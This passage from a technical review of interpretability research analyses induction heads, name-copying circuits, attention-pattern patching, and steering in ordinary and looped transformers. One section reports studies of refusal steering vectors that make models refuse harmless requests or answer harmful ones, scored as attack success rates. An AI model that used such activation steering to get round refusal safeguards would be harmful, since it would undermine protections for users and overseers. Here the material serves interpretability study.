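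One induction head also seemed to attend more to tokens that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the preceding token matched. This requires the head's keys to represent the token itself as well as the one before it. The last refinement allowed for this, which raised the total to 73.5%. The unexplained difference in loss fell from about 0.50 per token under the simple account to about 0.19.

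The three initial scores total 166%, so they cannot be the shares of the effect that pass through values, queries and keys. The errors are not additive either. Restricting the inputs one at a time left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, a total of about 134%, but restricting all three together left 71.8%. The same token can go wrong for more than one reason, and the measure counts any deviation from the original loss as an error, even an improvement. In one text, the intact model predicted "Folk" after "Newport" because the two words had appeared together earlier, but the next word was "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction and therefore did better on this token, which counted against the hypothesis.

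The scores show that most of what these heads copy depends on the single token they read, but where they look depends on several tokens and more than one rule. The idealised patterns in Scherlis's test also left part of the induction head's attention unexplained.

### Blocking induction attention in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied the question in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave the models labelled examples of a pattern and asked them to label a new case. In one task, a sequence such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and four random letters had the label "Bar". In another, the labels distinguished a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession.

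To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrences. They then compared two interventions on the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores. The first replaced each head's whole output with an average from unrelated text. The second only blocked the head's attention to tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. For the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, line breaks and colons.

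The table shows accuracy with ten examples and interventions on 3% of heads. Chance is 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
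| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the attention usually did somewhat less damage than removing the heads, though the results were close when the intervention covered only 1% of heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage in every pattern-recognition test. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads rely mainly on this attention pattern.

Blocking a head from attending to its usual tokens can do more harm than removing the head. A blocked head still spreads its attention over the remaining tokens and copies from them, so it may promote a wrong answer, whereas removal replaces its output with a constant average. This misdirected copying could explain the extra damage in InternLM2-20B. Blocking the same number of unrelated tokens would help show how much damage comes from losing the right tokens and how much from attending to others.

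Blocking also doesn't separate attention from content in the way that a pattern patch does, because removing a token's weight also removes everything the head would have copied from that token. The experiment therefore locates the tokens that the heads depend on, but it can't show whether a different prompt would change the heads' output through their weights or through their values. Some of the agreement between the two interventions may also be a floor effect. With five examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on repeated letters fell from 67.3% to 50.0% with 3% of heads removed and to 53.2% with their induction attention blocked, leaving little room for a further drop.

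Other studies of larger models removed whole heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reported in 2025 that removing one leading induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on pattern recognition, while removing more than three effectively disabled it. In a test on artificial token sequences, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that setting all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, but a model with 3 billion stayed above chance. Induction heads therefore matter in larger models too, but several heads can contribute to the same task, and other mechanisms may also contribute. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* notes that later research found induction heads operating in parallel with other mechanisms,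 which qualifies the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

### From the answer back to the repeated name

Completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" requires a longer chain of heads. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, using path patching at each step to find the heads that affected the ones they had already identified.

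Three Name Mover Heads write the answer at the final "to". On average, they give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in favour of that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues tested the OV part separately from the attention pattern. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as if the head were attending only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three Name Movers, the name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Name Movers therefore copy almost any name they attend to, and whether the model answers "Mary" or "John" depends on which name that is.

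Two other heads also attend to the names but lower their logits, reducing the model's preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculate that they help hedge the model's predictions. Moving attention towards a name can therefore raise or lower its logit, depending on the head.

Four earlier heads direct the Name Movers' attention by changing the Name Movers' queries. Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the subject of the second clause, here John. At the final "to", these heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", and their output at "to" steers the Name Movers away from that name.

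The experiments support an indirect effect, in which the S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Movers' attention and the Name Movers change the logits. Descriptions of the circuit sometimes get this link wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account generated by GPT-5 in which the S-Inhibition Heads suppress the logit of the subject's name at the final position, which would be a direct effect on the output.

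### A name and a position

The S-Inhibition Heads could reduce the Name Movers' attention to a particular name or to a particular position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues built donor sentences that kept one and changed the other. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but its first mention is now where Mary's was. Replacing both names with random ones changes the names but keeps their positions.

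They patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from these sentences into the original and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| | Original position | Other name's position |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone made the model favour "John" on average, while changing the name alone only weakened its preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues fitted the six results with a sum in which the position contributes 2.31 in either direction and the name contributes 0.99. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

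In the four corner cells, inverting the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, inverting the name lowers it by 1.78, and inverting both lowers it by 6.71. The two separate effects nearly add up here, since their sum is 0.39, or about 6%, short of the combined effect. Both kinds of information are parts of the S-Inhibition Heads' output, however, so this comparison does not test whether pattern and value effects add up.

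These patches act at the last position, where the S-Inhibition Heads write their output, so the values at the first "Mary" and "John" stay the same. The patch can therefore change which name the Name Movers copy only by changing the Name Movers' attention weights. When the patch inverted both the name and the position, the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it.

The position seems to be relative. Adding words to the start of the sentences, without changing the distance between the two mentions of John, changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. Wang and colleagues expect most of the signal to be about how far back the first mention is, but they did not work out how the model encodes this distance.

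### How the position reaches the S-Inhibition Heads

The S-Inhibition Heads transmit the position of the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so other heads must have brought that information there. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads at the second "John" into the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, keys and values. Patching the values had the largest effect, and patching the queries had no significant effect.

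Four heads stood out in the value experiment. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" ("went"). All four attend to a position set by the first mention of the name, and Wang and colleagues proposed that they pass this position on.

They tested the proposal by replacing the four heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-Inhibition Heads caused. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The four heads therefore supply the position but not the name, which the S-Inhibition Heads presumably get from the second "John".

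Patching a head's whole output changes every route from it, so the 88% covers all of those routes, not just the one through the S-Inhibition Heads' values. The evidence for the value route comes from the path-patching experiment, which also showed that the keys matter to some extent. The two duplicate-token heads affected the keys as well as the values, but in the opposite direction. When they help the model through one input and hinder it through another, an ordinary ablation measures only the net effect.

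As in the repeated-text circuit, an induction head can find "went" only if the key there contains information about the preceding "John". Wang and colleagues patched the keys at this position and found two heads with a clear effect, both attending mainly to the previous token. They also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries, the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2, and found no significant effect.

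The main route from the previous-token heads to the answer therefore alternates between the two kinds of influence:

| Sending heads | Receiving heads | Input that changes | Effect on the receiving heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Keys | They find the token after the first "John" |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-Inhibition Heads | Values | They copy different content from the second "John" |
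| S-Inhibition Heads | Name Mover Heads | Queries | They attend to "Mary" instead of "John" |

Information that one head copies as content can thus determine where the next head attends. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the induction heads produce a position signal or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John".

### What one percentage leaves out

Wang and colleagues did not run frozen-pattern experiments on this circuit, but the result should depend on which heads' attention patterns are frozen, as with the relay and gaze heads in the image task. Most of the effect of ablating the duplicate-token heads should remain if only the S-Inhibition Heads' patterns are frozen, but disappear if only the Name Movers' patterns are frozen. Reporting a single percentage for the behaviour would hide this difference.

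The overall score for the circuit has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads, replaced the rest with average activations and retained 87% of the model's logit difference. But a simpler circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers scored about as well. A search for sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that the score compares averages, so prompts on which the circuit does too well can cancel out those on which it does badly.

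The route can also change with the prompt. Wang and colleagues used their account to design harder sentences, adding a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control sentences that repeated John's name instead. In the harder sentences, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary". The experiments on the original prompts found changes mainly in what these heads copied, but here their attention pattern changed as well, which a measurement on the original prompts would not predict.

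The same head can contribute directly to the prediction in one task and act mainly by changing what later heads attend to in another. The two induction heads in the name circuit also behave as ordinary induction heads on repeated random tokens, where they rank among the 20 heads that contribute most to the correct next token. A pattern-preserving ablation would measure that direct contribution. In the sentence about Mary and John, these heads influence the answer mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to, so the same ablation would miss most of their effect.

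## Steering a model's refusals: an effect that survives frozen attention

The experiments on names compared two prompts, but steering changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. The experimenter adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at a chosen layer to shift the responses towards some behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control whether a model refuses a request in *What Drives Representation Steering?* The steered and unsteered runs can use the same text, so an attention pattern stored from one run fits the tokens of the other.

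Once added, the vector stays in the residual stream, so it can change the queries, keys and values of every later head. It can also act through the MLPs or reach the logits directly.

Cheng and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, adding the vector at every token of the prompt and the response. Depending on its sign, the vector makes a model either refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. They used 100 requests of each kind and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that were not refusals.

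### Freezing attention while the model writes

Most frozen-pattern experiments measure the prediction of a single token. A refusal is a whole response, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Cheng and colleagues therefore froze the attention patterns again at every step:

1. Run the model without steering on the prompt and the response so far, and store the attention weights in every layer.
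2. Run it on the same text with steering, but replace the attention weights in every layer with the stored ones.
3. Add the most likely next token from the second run to the response, and start again.

This stops the vector from changing any attention pattern within a run, but steering can still influence attention through the text. Once a steered response has begun with an apology, the unsteered run also takes the apology as input, which affects its attention patterns. The stored patterns are therefore not those of the response the unsteered model would have written. This makes no difference at the first token, because both runs have only the prompt as input. Cheng and colleagues believe that refusals usually show early in a response.

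They froze the values in the same way, storing value vectors instead of attention weights. This removes every change in the values, including changes caused by the steering vector's effect on earlier heads and MLPs. The attention patterns can still change.

Two narrower ablations remove only the vector's direct effects. In one, Cheng and colleagues rescale the vector to match the model's normalisation, then subtract it from the input to each head's value calculation during a steered run. The values can still change through the outputs of earlier components. In the other, they subtract the vector from the inputs to the MLPs.

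### What each ablation removes

The table shows how much of the steering effect each ablation removes, in percentage points of the success rate. The first row gives the whole effect, which is the difference between the steered and unsteered rates.

| | Gemma, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Qwen, harmless | Qwen, harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
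| Whole effect of steering | 99 | 80 | 97 | 83 | 98 | 79 | 89.3 |
| Lost with attention frozen | 3 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 8.83 |
| Lost with values frozen | 57 | 74 | 96 | 60 | 47 | 50 | 64.00 |
| Lost without direct effect on values | 35 | 60 | 86 | 38 | 17 | 46 | 47.00 |
| Lost without direct effect on MLPs | 29 | 23 | 50 | 76 | 60 | 33 | 45.17 |

All these results are for one kind of steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. The losses Cheng and colleagues report as percentages are differences between two rates, in percentage points. For example, Llama's success rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 70% with attention frozen, a loss of 15 points, or 18% of the steering effect. Averaged over the six tests, freezing attention removed about a tenth of the effect.

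Freezing attention removes both the pattern term and the interaction term, so a small loss is fairly strong evidence that this kind of steering doesn't need the vector to redirect attention. Some helpful and harmful changes in attention may still have cancelled out. With 100 requests per test, the smallest losses amount to only a few responses.

Removing the direct effect on values causes a loss of 47, which is 73.4% of the loss of 64 from freezing the values. This ratio ranges from 36% for Qwen on harmless requests to 92% for Qwen on harmful ones. The average losses from removing the direct effects on values and on MLPs are too close to rank values above MLPs. In two of the six tests, removing the direct effect on MLPs caused a larger loss than freezing all the values.

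The losses can't be added up. Those from freezing the values and from removing the direct effect on MLPs total 109 points, but steering changes the success rate by only 89 points on average. The vector can change an MLP's output, which then changes the values that later heads read, and either ablation blocks this route. The success rate also depends only on whether each response is a refusal or an answer. If it takes both contributions to switch a response from one to the other, removing either one eliminates the whole measured effect on that response.

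Cheng and colleagues would also have needed a run with both patterns and values frozen to calculate the interaction between them. That run would show how much of the steering effect passes through attention heads in total.

Incoherent text can also lower the success rate, even when the steering itself still works. For harmless requests, Cheng and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an incoherent response would count as a failure to induce refusal. For harmful requests, a separate classifier labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and it would probably label an incoherent response safe. Some of the larger losses could therefore reflect general damage to the model. The same problem could only have made the small loss from freezing attention look larger than it was.

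### The strongest routes through the model

Cheng and colleagues also traced the effect of steering through individual edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. As in path patching, they treated a head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers. Qwen has 195,865 such edges from the steering layer onwards, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They measured the logit difference between the steered model's most likely next token and the unsteered model's. They skipped positions where the two tokens were the same, and used only requests for which steering had changed the response.

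About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect on this measure. The next table compares the edges that enter attention with the strongest edges in these circuits (the top 100 for Gemma, 1,000 for Llama and 1,500 for Qwen).

| | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all edges that enter queries or keys | 69% | 78% | 81% |
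| Share of the strongest edges that do so | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Share of all edges that enter values | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| Share of the strongest edges that do so | 16% | 32% | 24% |

At least half of the strongest edges in each model enter MLPs, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely. They name this as a limitation.

The circuits and the ablations, two quite different methods, also rank the models in the same order. Gemma has no strong edges into queries or keys and lost the least with attention frozen, 4.5 points on average. Qwen lost 9 points. Llama lost 13 and has the largest share of such edges. Three models are too few to establish a relationship.

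Routes into the queries make up more than a third of the edges in the Llama and Qwen circuits, though few of them are strong. Estimating edges one at a time could miss an effect that several heads share, but the frozen-attention runs hold every head's attention pattern fixed at the same time.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the circuit analysis on Gemma and Llama with two steering vectors learned by training. These vectors pointed in rather different directions from the first one and from each other, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10%. At most 10.8% of the strongest edges for the learned vectors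 entered queries or keys. Attention probably plays a weak role in steering with these vectors too, although the frozen-attention test did not include them.

### Why a constant vector might move attention so little

Part of the answer follows from the attention formula. Let $u$ be the steering vector, and leave aside normalisation and the encoding of token positions. Adding $u$ at every position changes the score between positions $i$ and $j$ to

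$$(q_i + W_Q u)\cdot(k_j + W_K u) = q_i\cdot k_j + (W_Q u)\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot W_K u + W_Q u\cdot W_K u$$

The last two terms, which come from the change in the keys, are the same for every position $j$ that the head can read, so the softmax cancels them. Adding the same vector to every key therefore doesn't change the attention weights.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this for the bias, a constant that some models add to every key, and tested it by replacing biases with random numbers. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa-large stayed at 96.44% when they replaced the key biases. It fell to 70.07% with random query biases and to 49.08%, about chance, with random value biases.

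In the steered score, the term $(W_Q u)\cdot k_j$ remains. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, show how such a change to the query affects the attention weights. Without the constant scaling of scores, the ratio between the weights on positions $j$ and $m$ changes by a factor of

$$e^{(W_Q u)\cdot(k_j - k_m)}$$

The head therefore shifts its attention only if the change in its query fits some keys better than others.

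The values have no such cancellation. Each value changes by $W_V u$, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output becomes

$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}(v_j + W_V u) = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}v_j + W_O W_V u$$

The last term is the vector's direct effect on the values. It is the same whatever the head attends to, so freezing the attention pattern can't remove it.

In a working model, none of this is exact. Normalisation divides the vector at each position by a different amount, so the size of $u$ varies between positions. Cheng and colleagues include this in their derivation and find that the head still adds a vector in a fixed direction, but the vector's size depends on the text. They call this direction the head's steering value vector. The models they tested also rotate keys according to position, so the key terms in the scores don't cancel completely.

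To see what the steering value vectors represent, Cheng and colleagues compared them with the model's output vocabulary. One head in Gemma turned all three steering vectors into a direction associated with words meaning "forbidden". For one of the learned vectors, the heads' steering value vectors matched words about refusal or harm, even though the steering vector itself matched no meaningful words. The paper shows selected examples from each head's top 20 words and gives the full lists in an appendix.

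The formula explains why the direct effect on values remains when attention is frozen, but not why the change in the queries has so little effect. Cheng and colleagues note in their appendix that the added score terms are rank-one matrices, but they don't offer this as an explanation for the small effect of attention, and any fuller account is conjecture.

The vector may be too weak to change the queries much at the strengths used for steering. Torop and colleagues added separate vectors to queries and values in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and measured how strong each could be before more than 3% of responses became incoherent or ungrammatical. The limit for queries was three to eight times the limit for values. When one vector feeds both, as in residual-stream steering, a strength that suits the values may therefore have little effect through the queries. But Torop and colleagues did not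 test refusals, and the higher limit is only indirect evidence about the role of queries in Cheng and colleagues' models.

Steering through attention can work. A vector added only to the queries can affect the model only by changing where heads attend, and in Torop and colleagues' tests it often produced the intended behaviour. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that such vectors draw attention away from tokens that the model needs for other tasks. Query steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one example, the steered model responded that the price of a pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the vector most responsible for shifting attention, accuracy recovered to 66.6%.

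This kind of damage would not show up in a refusal rate, so steering could still shift attention in ways that matter for other tasks, even given Cheng and colleagues' result. Luo and colleagues left residual-stream steering to future work because it changes queries, keys, values and MLPs all at once.

### Beyond refusals

Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and they caution that some of their findings may be specific to it. They also applied the vectors at only one layer in each model.

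A test on mathematical reasoning partly supports this. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. They added one of these vectors just before the model's last layer, so it passed through only one more round of attention, and varied which parts of that layer received it.

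In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than half of the gain remained when the vector skipped attention and entered the residual stream just before the MLP. Giving the vector to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but giving it to the values of one head restored the rest of the gain. Since the queries and keys in that run did not receive the vector, the attention patterns could not have changed. A new vector trained to act after attention did equally well.

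The result for Llama 3.1 8B was less clear. Skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head's queries, keys or values accounted for the rest. Sinii and colleagues suggest that several heads contribute together, but it is unclear whether they do so through attention patterns or values. A vector trained to be added after attention again matched the original, so steering can produce the gain without attention even if the original vector used it. The test also covers only the end of the model, whereas a vector added in the middle layers could change many later attention patterns.

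The task may matter as much as the model. Torop and colleagues tried to make models more truthful and found that Llama did better with query steering on multiple-choice questions (84.4% correct, against 79.0% with value steering). When the model wrote its own answers, value steering did better, with 83.1% of answers both true and informative, against 65.8% with query steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering helps on multiple-choice questions because the prompt contains the right answer and the model can attend to it. With a refusal vector, attention heads don't need to find a particular token, because the experimenter has added the vector at every position. Whether this holds in looped models, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, is a separate question.

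## Following links in a graph: patches that predict different answers

A looped Transformer runs the same stack of layers several times, and the output of each pass, or loop, is the input to the next. Every loop uses the same weights, so two loops can do different things only because the residual stream entering them differs. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such language models, named Ouro. The larger one, Ouro-2.6B, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times.

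In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked what determines which operation a loop performs. They steered looped models from one operation to another, then patched attention patterns to see how the steering worked. In one test, a pattern patch and an output patch should produce different answers.

### Walking along ten links

Each prompt lists ten links between ten nodes, such as A→B, with one link out of each node and one into it. The prompt then gives a starting node and the number of links to follow, and the model has to name the node where the walk ends. The links change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to read them from the prompt.

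Wu and colleagues trained small models with two layers of four heads each, run for six loops, on walks of up to eight links. They call these models D8L6, for depth eight and six loops. A model can't complete an eight-link walk in six loops by following only one link per loop. In one model, the prediction read out after each loop moved forward two nodes in some loops and one in others.

To steer a model, they let it finish an eight-link walk, applied a learned linear map to the residual stream at every position, and then ran the same layers once more. They trained one map to make this extra loop give the next node on the walk and another to make it give the node after that, keeping the model's own weights fixed. In the first model they studied, the extra loop gave the next node 48.2% of the time without a map and 99.6% with the one-link map. With the two-link map, it gave the node two links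 ahead 98.2% of the time.

The map treats each position separately, so only the model's layers can look up a link. The map's results therefore also depend on what those layers have learned. Wu and colleagues trained five more pairs of small models for eight loops, identical except that one model in each pair was also trained to predict the next node on the walk at every loop. With maps, the models with this extra training followed one extra link in 100% of cases but two in only 13.2%. The models trained only on the final answer followed one extra link in 66.5% of cases and two in 50.5%.

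Unlike the refusal vectors, the learned map also multiplies each position's vector by a matrix. This can change some keys more than others, so the change may not cancel in the softmax.

For Ouro-2.6B, Wu and colleagues wrote the links as sentences, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and asked who holds the letter after a given number of passes. They fine-tuned the model for 200 updates on questions about one to four passes. They then froze the model and trained a map, applied before the second, third and fourth loops, on questions about one to eight passes. The patching experiments all asked about eight passes. The model got none of 256 such questions right without the map and 251 right with it.

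### One pair of prompts, three answers

The test of patterns against outputs uses two steered runs with different sets of links. In the small models, run 1 has reached node C, and its prompt contains C→D, so it answers D. Run 2 has reached node A, and its prompt contains both A→B and C→E, so it answers B.

The tokens in the two prompts line up, so C's link is in the same place in both. If a head's attention pattern selects the link to read, inserting run 1's pattern into run 2 should make the head read C's link. The values at that position still come from run 2, so the answer should be E. An output patch transfers what the head read in run 1, so the answer should be D. If a patch has no effect, the answer stays B.

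In D8L6, Wu and colleagues patched one second-layer head at the position where the model gives its answer. Pattern patches gave E in 77.8% of cases, and output patches gave D in 80.9%. These figures are averaged over three models and include only cases in which B, D and E were different nodes and both unpatched runs were correct. The output patch falls about 19 points short of 100% even though it transfers everything the head wrote, so most of the pattern patch's shortfall probably comes from the rest of the model rather than from leaving the values unpatched.

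In Ouro, they patched 16 heads in three late layers during the fourth loop and kept all 256 pairs of prompts. Pattern patches gave E in 71.1% of cases, and output patches gave D in 93.8%. The full counts include several controls:

| Inserted into run 2 | B (run 2's answer) | D (run 1's answer) | E (run 1's link, run 2's content) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patterns | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
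| Values | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Outputs | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Patterns from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |
| Patterns of 16 other heads | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The value patch usually leaves B as the answer, but this is weak evidence that values don't matter. Wu and colleagues built each pair of rule sets to share seven links, so in most pairs the sentence that leads to B is the same in both prompts, and a head that keeps attending to it should still copy B. The exception is when run 1 starts with B. The sentence that names B in run 2 then names E in run 1, which could account for many of the 24 cases where the value patch gave E.

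### What a recovery score would miss

The model gave run 1's answer in 240 pairs when patterns and values changed together, and in none when only one of them changed. If we counted only how often a patch produced that answer, the pattern patch would score 0%, the same as the 16 unrelated heads, and the whole effect would appear to be interaction. But in most pairs the pattern patch did redirect the model, to a different answer that this measure doesn't count.

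Counting how often the patch removes run 2's answer would be misleading in another way, because more than half of the apparent effect could come from disrupting the model. The pattern patch reduces the number of B answers from 252 to 37, but patterns from the wrong loop also reduce it, to 137. The column for E separates the two patches clearly, with 182 cases for the pattern patch and none for the wrong-loop patch. A recovery score based on the logits of B and D has the same problem as counting B answers, as in Nanda's example of an intervention that scores 50% without transferring anything.

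The third answer also rules out the possibility that the attention patterns identify the answer itself rather than the place where it is stored. D has its own link elsewhere in the prompt. If run 1's heads attended to the name D there, patching their patterns into run 2 would produce D without transferring any values. The patch never produced D in Ouro, which is good evidence that the patterns select the link to read.

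*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) had already scored patches against three answers. Suppose the donor prompt asks for the city in one story, and the recipient prompt asks for the main character's name in another. After a patch, the model might still give the recipient's name, or it might give the donor's city or the city in the recipient's story. Variengien and Winsor patched the residual stream at the last position of Pythia-2.8b, an ordinary Transformer. Patches at early layers left the recipient's name as the answer, and patches at late layers produced the donor's city. Patches around layers 15 and 16 produced the city in the recipient's story as reliably as the intact model answers its questions. The experiment shows where the model has processed the question but not yet retrieved the answer. It can't separate attention patterns from values, because the residual stream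 feeds both.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, patched attention patterns in another ordinary Transformer, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their prompts placed objects in boxes, swapped two of them and asked what one box contained. Patching one group of heads with patterns from a prompt that pointed to a different box position raised the logit of the object at that position in the recipient prompt by 6.79. When the donor prompt differed only in its objects, patching the same heads raised the logit of the donor's object by only 0.26. The separation therefore also occurs in models that aren't looped.

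Wu and colleagues also disrupted the heads by replacing their queries, then restored the original outputs of the selected heads. This corrected 74.0% of the resulting errors in D8L6 and all 249 in Ouro, while restoring comparison heads corrected 0.5% in D8L6 and none in Ouro. Restoration is weaker evidence about what a head does. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, Quirke (2026) found that heads can pass a restoration test and still fail to carry the computation into a different prompt. The pattern patch between two sets of links tests that kind of transfer.

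### Steering with patterns alone

Wu and colleagues next tested whether attention patterns alone could reproduce the effect of the linear map. They ran each prompt with and without steering and swapped chosen heads' patterns between the two runs, while each run kept its own values. For those heads only, this replays the steered patterns in the unsteered run and freezes the patterns in the steered run as they were without steering.

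| Correct answers | D8L6, one extra link | Ouro, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered run | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Unsteered run with steered patterns | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Steered run with unsteered patterns | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |
| Steered run | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |

In D8L6, steering adds 60.5 percentage points. Replay restores 22.4 of them, or 37%, and freezing removes 31.6, or 52%. In Ouro, replay restores 99% of the effect and freezing removes all of it. By contrast, most of the effect of refusal steering survived when every pattern was frozen.

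All four controls in Ouro scored zero. Wu and colleagues inserted the steered values alone, attention patterns from an unrelated set of links, patterns from the second loop, and steered patterns in 16 other heads of the same layers. The values alone can't restore the answer if the heads still attend to the wrong sentence. Both runs use the same prompt, so the sentence containing the answer is already present in the unsteered run, and the heads only need to attend to it.

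Both runs share a prompt, so the link that the steered run reads has the same destination in the unsteered run. This experiment therefore doesn't have separate answers for D and E. The test with two different sets of links provides the evidence that patterns select a link rather than point to the answer's name.

### Switching between one link and two

Wu and colleagues used the two maps for D8L6 to test the choice between operations more directly. They ran the same prompt with the one-link map and the two-link map, then swapped the attention patterns of all four second-layer heads at every position between the runs. With patterns from the two-link run, the one-link run gave the two-link answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. The reverse patch raised one-link answers in the two-link run from 0.5% to 78.5%.

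The two switching rates behind these averages differed widely between models trained from different random seeds. In the first model, seed 6, they were only 45.4% and 60.9%, so the other two, seeds 10 and 13, must have averaged about 76% and 87%.

Replay achieved 37% of the available improvement overall, but its effect varied even more between models. In seed 10, steered patterns raised accuracy from 68.3% to 93.8%, about four-fifths of the available improvement. Changing a single head raised it to 89.4%. The reported averages imply that accuracy in the other two models rose on average from about 25% to 46%, little more than a quarter of the available improvement.

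The three models are also not a random sample. Wu and colleagues chose seeds 10 and 13 because their predictions, like seed 6's, sometimes advanced by one link per loop and sometimes by two. In three of the other seeds, applying the two-link map twice reached the right node in 85% to 98% of cases, but applying the one-link map twice did so in only 18% to 23%. Exchanging patterns might not switch between the two operations as well in a model that has learned mainly one of them.

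### Why the patch does more in Ouro

The two experiments patched different parts of the computation, and several differences between them favour a larger effect in Ouro. The gap between 37% and 99% therefore doesn't show that attention matters more in large models.

In the replay experiment, Wu and colleagues changed D8L6's patterns only in the second layer and only at the answer position. The map had altered the residual stream at every position before the loop began, so it could also act through the first layer, through the values, or directly on the output. Replay leaves all of these routes unsteered, while freezing leaves them steered. The switching test covered every position and had a strong effect, but it compared two steered runs, so its percentages don't measure how much the extra positions would add to replay.

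The old answer may also interfere. Before the extra loop, D8L6 has already computed where the eight-link walk ends, and the residual stream at the answer position presumably still represents that node. Steering may have to weaken the old answer as well as direct a head to the next link, but a pattern patch would only direct the head. Wu and colleagues say that other parts of the state affect whether the patch works, but they did not test this explanation.

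In Ouro, the map acts before three of the four loops, and the patch is applied in the last one. By then the steered run has probably worked out most of the walk, and its attention patterns can point to the sentence that contains the answer. Replaying those patterns gives the unsteered run the result of that work. The steering may have passed partly through values in the second and third loops before it affected the patterns in the fourth, just as the relay heads in the image task passed on a location through their values. The result of 248 out of 256 therefore shows that patterns carry the effect in the last loop, but not that they carry it in the earlier ones.

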